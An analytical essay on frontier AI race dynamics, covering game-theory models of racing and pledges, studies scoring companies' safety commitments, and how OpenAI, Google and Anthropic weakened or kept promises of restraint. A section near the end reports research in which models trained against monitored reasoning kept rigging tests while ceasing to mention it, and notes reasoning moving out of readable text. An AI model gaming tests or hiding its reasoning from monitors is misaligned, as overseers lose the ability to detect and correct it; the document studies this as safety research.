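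In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled a race in which only players who break a safety pledge are punished. Before the race, each player can offer to pledge, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. A player can sign and comply, sign and cheat, or refuse. Those who refuse are not punished, but a player willing to pledge also skips precautions when its rival refuses, so refusing gives no advantage over a careful opponent.

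Pledges improve the outcome mostly when risk is in the middle range, especially the lower part of that range, where players who keep their pledges and punish those who break them become the most common type. At low risk, players who openly refuse to pledge dominate, and at high risk, players act safely without pledging.

The result depends on how much speed a punisher loses by punishing. In the favorable case, a punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1 from the cheat. The cheat slows from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher is now faster. If the punisher loses as much speed as it takes away, it stops while the cheat keeps moving, so some cheats survive. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead, so that no player gives up speed to punish, but a penalty half as large protects safety less well.

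A pledge with no penalty doesn't change the payoffs, so a cheat can sign it and race anyway. The companies that signed the White House and Seoul commitments are in nearly this position. Bad publicity might hurt them somewhat, but it seems unlikely to cut a developer's speed by two-thirds. A government that controlled the supply of chips could slow a developer that much.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

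In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers a "takeoff" from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn, which lowers the danger at each later stage.

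Two forces make developers go faster than they would choose to together. The first is a contest for commercial leadership, in which a developer that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning the prize. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a catastrophe caused by any developer ruins all three, while each counts only the damage to its own business.

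| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is the one that maximizes the three companies' joint profits, without counting anyone else's losses. It nearly halts capability research. Takeoff still finishes within six years because computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount.

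To compare the two forces, Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. The measure is total hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole takeoff. (A total of 1.39 corresponds to the 75 percent chance of catastrophe.) Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, which is simply the monthly discount rate. For a racing developer the figure is

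3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825.

The first term is the discount rate multiplied by three, because each developer counts only a third of the hazard. The second term represents the contest and is ten times as large. It depends on the value of a month's head start (0.075), the number of rivals to take the prize from (two), and the prize's share of the industry's value (half).

The contest's share of the danger can be well below ten-elevenths, because the two forces multiply each other and the share depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second eliminates 39 percent.

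In the model, each developer races harder when there are more competitors. With two developers, they spend 11 percent of their computing power on capabilities and run a 53 percent risk. With four developers, they spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk rises to 81 percent.

### What one developer can achieve alone

If one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, as the common rule would require, and the others are free to respond, they cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction when the same limit binds all three.

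Eighteen percentage points would still be a large benefit to the world, but the developer would give up nearly all its chance of the prize to provide it. By Gan's formulas, it would finish about four years after its rivals and its chance would fall from one in three to about 1 percent, so few investors would finance that choice.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about commitments by a single company. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. An article from UChicago Harris (2026), where the first two work, explains that competitors should slow down too if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, which can leave all of them better off.

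In Gan's model, rivals may respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down or by speeding up. With three developers, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would be worth without it. With five developers, the prize must be worth more than fifteen times what each company would be worth without it. Gan's main example falls exactly on the boundary between the two responses, so a small amount of restraint by one developer has no effect on the others. The two models therefore do not show that restraint will generally spread. Rivals must also find a company's promise to be cautious believable before they respond to it.

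Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree with Gan that more competitors bring more risk. They also find that once there are enough firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect the result to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained that a firm that drops out would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain how executives can sincerely warn about AI while they keep building it and ask for regulation.

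### Which numbers Gan assumed

The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the number of companies are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The size of the prize, the discount rate and the growth of computing power are assumptions too. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capabilities, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose exactly that share. The model therefore shows how fierce competition would have to be to produce such a race, and how much a common rule would slow it, but not that competition is actually this fierce.

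The calculation fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes developers settle on 50 percent. If the contest stays at its original strength, they race even harder. The calculation also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, because developers would then go faster than 50 percent even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, which are below that limit. But those researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed takeoff, and Gan reasonably expects the risk to be higher if there is one.

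If the risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent. The contest then explains less than half of the difference, averaged over both orders of removal. The advantage of a common rule is therefore a more robust result than the exact number of months or the share that Gan attributes to the contest.

### Audits without a speed limit

Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Gan concluded that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit speed and each developer still gains as much as before from going faster.

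Audits could still make development safer. If they led every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Part of the benefit would be lost because developers who feel safer race harder, raising the share they use for capabilities from 50 to 75 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

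The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the design of Gan's model. Each developer picks one share at the start and keeps it, so no developer can learn what a rival is doing and respond. An auditor might help with pacing, deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, mainly by telling developers what their rivals are doing.

Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer would bear the full hazard of its own research. Gan concedes that real releases come late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals could use them. The model also leaves out people who would misuse the published findings, because the only catastrophe it includes is loss of control.

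### When rivals can see each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily but more slowly than the developers' top speed. There is danger only when the more advanced developer is ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster ends both developers' profits. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

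Which outcomes are stable depends on the hazard that racing creates. Let α be the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety as a fraction of top speed. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the developers cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is unstable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these values, both racing and pacing are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, this range runs from 0.5 to 1. Faster safety research favors pacing because developers gain less by running ahead of it.

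In the middle range, the same payoffs can lead to pacing or racing, depending on which the developers expect from each other. A shared expectation, and so a norm, could therefore make the most difference here. Pacing can hold because each developer knows that if it breaks away, the other will start racing too. But if safety is already too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing.

Hidden progress weakens this threat. Developers use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breach only after a delay. A developer that raced unseen for six months while safety advanced at half speed would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, and would keep it even after the rival responded. Pacing in the middle range therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by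 working inside the companies.

Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models developers that can never restart once they stop. If developers learn of each other's decisions very slowly, or if each has too little trust that the other is rational enough ever to stop, both may race until disaster strikes. But with moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each developer may wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. This temptation disappears only when detection is very fast, so partial transparency is not always better than none.

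These papers also assume that a disaster hurts winner and loser alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats falling behind as certain doom and reaches the opposite conclusion, that a higher risk of catastrophe makes racing rational in more situations, because even a slim chance of surviving as the winner is better than none. Whether warnings about AI encourage restraint may therefore depend on what people think will happen to whoever comes second. A company that comes second can still sell a good product, but a government that believes a rival's AI would give that rival permanent control has more reason to race.

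### Identity, stigma, employees and persuasion

The players in all these racing models hold back only when doing so benefits them, so none would behave as the United States did when it refrained from using gas in the Pacific war. A model could reproduce this restraint by adding a penalty for violating the norm, but researchers would still have to explain where the penalty came from, as Price did for gas by tracing a century of history.

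Stigma and identity would mostly work through that missing cost. A company that sees itself as responsible, or fears being known for breaking a promise, has less to gain from racing than its revenue suggests. Fudenberg and Koh note that developers who cared about harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain. But identity can also encourage racing if a company believes that only it is fit to lead.

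The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker. None of their payoffs include the possibility that racing could slow a company down, for example if a quarter of its best researchers resigned over a dangerous training run.

Persuasion is the hardest part to add to the models because it changes inputs that they treat as fixed. In the five-developer example, if a campaigner lowered one threshold from 2 to 1, restraint would spread from one developer to all five. Granovetter's arithmetic explains why this would work, but it doesn't show how a campaigner could lower the threshold.

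## Scoring AI companies against their commitments

In the models of pledges, players who break a promise are easy to identify and punish. With real AI promises, someone first has to decide what counts as keeping them. Several groups have tried to do this by dividing the promises into small items and scoring each company on each one.

### From a promise to a score

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had made the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count.

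The commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a program to detect insider threats, and limiting access to people who need it for their jobs. Anthropic had described the first two but had not specifically said who could reach the weights, so it scored 67 percent. OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67 percent, missing only the insider program. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (One table in the paper gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23 percent.)

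| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

Over all 30 indicators, the companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent.

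The table's highest figure, for marking AI-generated content, is somewhat too high because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent. The lowest figure, for protecting model weights, is somewhat too low because some of the signers largely do not develop models and so had little to protect.

A zero also means only that the researchers found no published evidence. Companies had promised to publish their actions on only one of the eight commitments, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Still, each of the three indicators on weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

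Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent. They would have agreed on about half by answering at random. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as the promise of "protecting children." They gave Meta that point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Even a careful scorer can do little more with such a vague promise than check that the company has done something related to it.

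### Did joining change what companies did?

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. They averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for those that signed in September.

Comparing companies by signing date is nearly the same as comparing them by Forum membership, because all six Forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only other July signer, scored 37 percent, below the September average. This is weak evidence that early signing without Forum membership is not associated with a high score, because it comes from one company, and Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in early 2024.

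Part of the Forum members' advantage comes from how the companies were scored. Members earned two of the 30 points largely for belonging to a body through which companies share information about risks. Those two points account for at most seven percentage points of a gap of about 34.

The rest of the gap has several possible explanations. Membership may have changed what companies did, since the Forum publishes technical reports partly meant to help them meet their commitments. Careful companies may also have been more willing to join. Or the members, which include some of the world's largest technology companies, may have more people to write safety documents. The order of events does not show which explanation is right, because four of the six members founded the Forum in the same month they signed the commitments.

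Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the promises better. This is very likely for at least one indicator, since all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which is also how they attract customers. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would have to score both these companies and similar ones that never signed on documents from before July 2023. If the signers improved more, the commitments would be a plausible cause.

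### Scoring the safety policies

By December 2025 twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, four of them after the summit, but METR counted only twelve of the promised safety policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

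The number of companies with frontier AI safety frameworks more than doubled during 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). That could be the start of a norm cascade, but the Seoul deadline of February 2025 probably explains much of the increase.

The policies also differ in what they cover. In METR's comparison, only six of the twelve list automated AI research among the dangers they address, and Meta's and xAI's are among those that do not. A company whose policy omits it could follow that policy exactly and still put no limit on recursive self-improvement.

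METR recorded whether a policy contained each element but did not rate the element's strength. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the same twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy could score up to 100 percent on each criterion, and a phrase like "we may consider" earned less than "we will." Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent.

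Aviation has had decades to develop its safety practices, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what an AI company would score if it copied the best existing policy on every criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median. The field's immaturity cannot explain the gap between those two scores, because at least one competitor had already made each of the stronger promises.

No company scored above 25 percent for stating how much risk it would accept. Most policies use words like "severe" without saying how anyone would measure severity. Several companies also judge a model's risk against what competitors have already released. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs and still comply with their own policies.

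The rankings depend heavily on what evidence the scorers consider. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the companies' policies and put Meta (21 percent) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20 percent). AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The Stelling study discloses that SaferAI, the nonprofit behind it, helped the Emirati company G42 write its policy, which came third in the study.

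These scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five newer versions, the first from February 2026.

### Similar promises in China

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, although the organizers had approached others. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) compared the two texts in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. In both, companies promise to red-team their models, be open about the models' capabilities and limitations, and set up internal safety organizations. Some of the language is identical, and Singer concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

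The Chinese companies adopted most of the Seoul promises, and their text goes further on data security and open-source models. But it leaves out the restraint at the center of the Seoul text, which is to set red lines in advance and decide what to do if a model crosses one. Singer suggests red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show its support for AI.

That may be changing slowly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) reports that five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. Signers are asked to pay more attention to misuse of AI in "frontier fields," which may refer to catastrophic misuse. The same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model policy with "yellow lines" as warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Companies are free to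 ignore the model policy. None of the three Chinese companies that have signed the Seoul commitments was among METR's twelve.

Chinese commitments also relate differently to the state. An industry alliance guided by a government ministry organized the 2024 commitments, and the alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for regulations on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. A Chinese company may keep such a promise because it expects it to become law rather than out of fear of other companies' disapproval.

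Scores based on public documents may underrate Chinese companies. A developer has to register a chatbot and pass a security assessment before releasing it to the public in China, and regulators see more of the results than outsiders do. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing what it found. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the official requirements mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security, not catastrophes.

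### The AI Safety Index

The broadest recent rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about from A to F, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The overall score is an average, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

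The table compares the results with the summer *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the winter *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
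| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | F (0.33) |

The letter grades make some of the changes look bigger than they are. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. xAI's decline was larger, and 2026 was the first year it did not answer the questionnaire. DeepSeek's score more than doubled and then halved within a year. Some of that may come from changes to the index, since the 2026 edition added a reviewer and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use.

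The grades were worst for "existential safety," which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F.

The institute also has its own views about what companies should do. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but someone who opposes such a ban would not count the first as a measure of safety. The institute also keeps each expert reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much they agreed.

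The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Companies also scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights in the study by Wang and colleagues, so neither rating can establish whether the weights are safe.

### Would a high scorer stop?

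These scores are a poor guide to whether a developer would hold back when doing so was expensive. The White House commitments contained no promise to stop, so Wang and colleagues could not score one. Many later policies do mention stopping, but Stelling and colleagues found that these passages were often discretionary and unclear about who would decide. The reviewers for the 2026 index had similar concerns. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

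The index also shows how a score can stay the same or rise while restraint weakens. According to its 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as the report's main finding. Yet the overall scores of the first three had barely changed since the winter, and Meta's had risen. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, although the reviewers wanted it to restore its commitment to pause. A framework can earn enough credit for detail, outside audits and clear responsibilities to outweigh the loss of that commitment, even though the commitment may matter more to a restraint norm than everything else in the framework.

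Scoring may still strengthen norms indirectly. It helps employees, journalists and customers identify companies that have fallen behind, and companies seem to respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But the easiest way for a company to raise its score is to improve its written commitments. California's law, by contrast, gives companies a reason to promise less, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework.

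A more useful record would list each time a model reached a danger threshold, whether the safeguards were ready, and, if not, how long the company delayed training or release. A delay that put a company three months behind a rival would be better evidence of restraint than any policy.

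## AI company commitments that were weakened, dropped or kept

When a developer changes its published policy, anyone can compare the old and new wording. Since the start of 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each removed or loosened a promise of restraint. Companies have also kept a few limits under pressure, in one case at the risk of serious losses.

### Military work at OpenAI and Google

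Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses of its models. On January 10 the company published a new version that still banned developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the rules more readable. Two days later, the news site The Intercept pointed out the missing words. OpenAI then said some national security work, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to protect open-source software, fitted its mission. By December 2024 it was working with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defenses against drones.

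The old rule depended mainly on who the customer was, which is fairly easy to check. The new one depends on what counts as using a weapon, and people can argue about whether a system for shooting down drones qualifies.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company responded with a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025. In its new principles, it promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights but rules out no particular use. Demis Hassabis and another senior executive, James Manyika, explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch criticized the change. The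 Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London wanted to join a union, partly because of it, but this was a much smaller reaction than the 2018 protest.

Meta opened its models to American defense agencies in November 2024, making it one of three companies that relaxed their limits on military work within thirteen months. They may have copied one another, but all three were also interested in the same large new customer.

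### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

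Six months earlier, Anthropic had similarly written in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

These clauses resemble the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, which helped deter gas attacks by letting countries reply in kind. But a developer that lowers its own safeguards does little to punish the rival that lowered them first, and it exposes the public to a second risky system. The developer also decides for itself whether the rival's system is dangerous enough to trigger the clause, whereas a gas attack would be obvious to both sides.

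### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy matched levels of capability with levels of safeguards, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

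The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several smaller revisions before the company dropped the promise. In October 2024 it doubled the longest interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied its "ASL-3" security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are convincing. For example, it had found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Still, a company can gradually lower its standards through revisions that each look sensible.

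Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, went much further. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are in the second group, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." A promise to delay survives in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

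- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

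Anthropic used to promise that it would stop regardless of what other developers did. Now, unless it has a clear lead, it waits for all its serious competitors. This leaves out the case in which Anthropic is level with its rivals and at least one of them is careless, which may well be the most likely case because several companies are so close together. In Granovetter's threshold model, an actor's threshold is the share of others who must act before it does. Anthropic's used to be near zero, and without a clear lead it now includes all its serious competitors. If every developer adopted the same rule and none had a clear lead, none would stop first.

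The new version is also stronger in some ways. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, and staff can report violations anonymously. These measures make it easier to find out what Anthropic is doing but do not oblige it to stop.

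Anthropic revised the policy twice more in April 2026 and again in May, according to its list of versions. The first of these revisions, version 3.1, kept the appendix on competitors.

### Whether pausing alone helps

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research, and the world could end up less safe. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

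Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The results of a long laboratory trial it supported to find out were still unclear, and more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. Some of the safeguards it might need later were also impossible for any company to provide alone. For example, the research organization RAND had judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

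Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. This is a fair point in its favor, since quietly weakening the requirements would have attracted less criticism.

Critics said the change discredits everyone's promises. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, was unsure whether a careful company could ever be right to race because it would do so more safely than its competitors. Soares argued that a company that takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to do everything in its power to change the circumstances that force it to race.

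Gan's model gives some support to the argument that a lone pause achieves little. In the model, a developer that slows down alone gives up nearly all its chance of winning the prize and removes only part of the danger. But the danger does fall, whereas Anthropic suggests that a lone pause could increase it. That would be true only if Anthropic's influence at the frontier prevented more harm than its racing adds, and Anthropic offers no estimate of either.

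Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, so competition was foreseeable. A promise to stop is mainly useful when rivals are pressing ahead. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen," which means it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether the company would keep it. Russia's neighbors similarly left the landmine treaty while they were still at peace.

### A refusal to the Pentagon

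Anthropic refused to remove two limits on military use in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. Its contract with the Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, barred the department from using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a private supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to agree.

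Amodei refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers that might be working for a foreign adversary. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

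OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. It said its contract contained similar limits, though critics thought they relied too heavily on existing law. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal. Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's US App Store that weekend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and OpenAI added wording on domestic surveillance.

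Anthropic's refusal is the best example so far of a developer keeping to a limit at a known cost, since it must have expected a rival to take the business. Employees and customers who had not been harmed themselves also punished the company that seemed to have given way, as people do when they enforce a norm. However, the limits were narrow. Anthropic was already working with the armed forces, and it objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough. The refusal also did not slow its research, whereas a pause would have stopped it.

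### Leaving a model's written reasoning alone

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this "chain of thought" and sometimes find plans to cheat, for instance by rigging the test that the model's code has to pass. An obvious next step is to penalize the model for writing such plans.

OpenAI researchers tested training pressure on models' chains of thought in *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper. A little of this pressure made models more capable and better behaved, but with too much, they kept cheating and stopped writing about it. The paper suggested that developers might have to accept somewhat worse models in exchange for reasoning that people can trust, a loss it called a "monitorability tax." A developer that accepts this loss is showing restraint, because it gives up a training method that works in the short run. Mowshowitz already treats that method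 as close to a taboo in the title of his commentary on the paper, *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

In October 2026 Google reported a similar result from a small training run that put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The frequency of words related to cheating fell by 61 percent during the run, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs are a good measure of actual cheating, the total amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning was probably responsible.

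The run was not part of a production model, so it does not show whether Google would leave the reasoning alone in a model it sells. This limit could become an ordinary professional norm more easily than the others described here, because the line is clear and engineers can test the reason for it themselves.

But compliance is hard to check. Outsiders know about this run only because Google reported it. Cheng also pointed out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had unusually strong control over what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not exist yet.

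A developer can also follow the rule against penalizing a model's written reasoning and still lose the ability to read how the model thinks. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the written sequence. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed the concern this caused. According to the summary of the report in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, nobody had yet seen the technique cause problems with Astra in practice. But if models come to do most of their reasoning where nobody can read it, the rule will protect very little.

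### Holding back capabilities and findings

OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework. The company still planned to release the model broadly but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

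On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called the joint statement rare.

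Two rival companies therefore gave up credit for a striking result. Anthropic had recently published other work on cryptography, so habit alone doesn't explain its secrecy. But both companies had strong reasons of their own to keep quiet, because their systems depend on the same cryptography and they need until the first half of 2027 to replace it. They also had a familiar rule to follow, since security researchers have long warned defenders before publishing a flaw.

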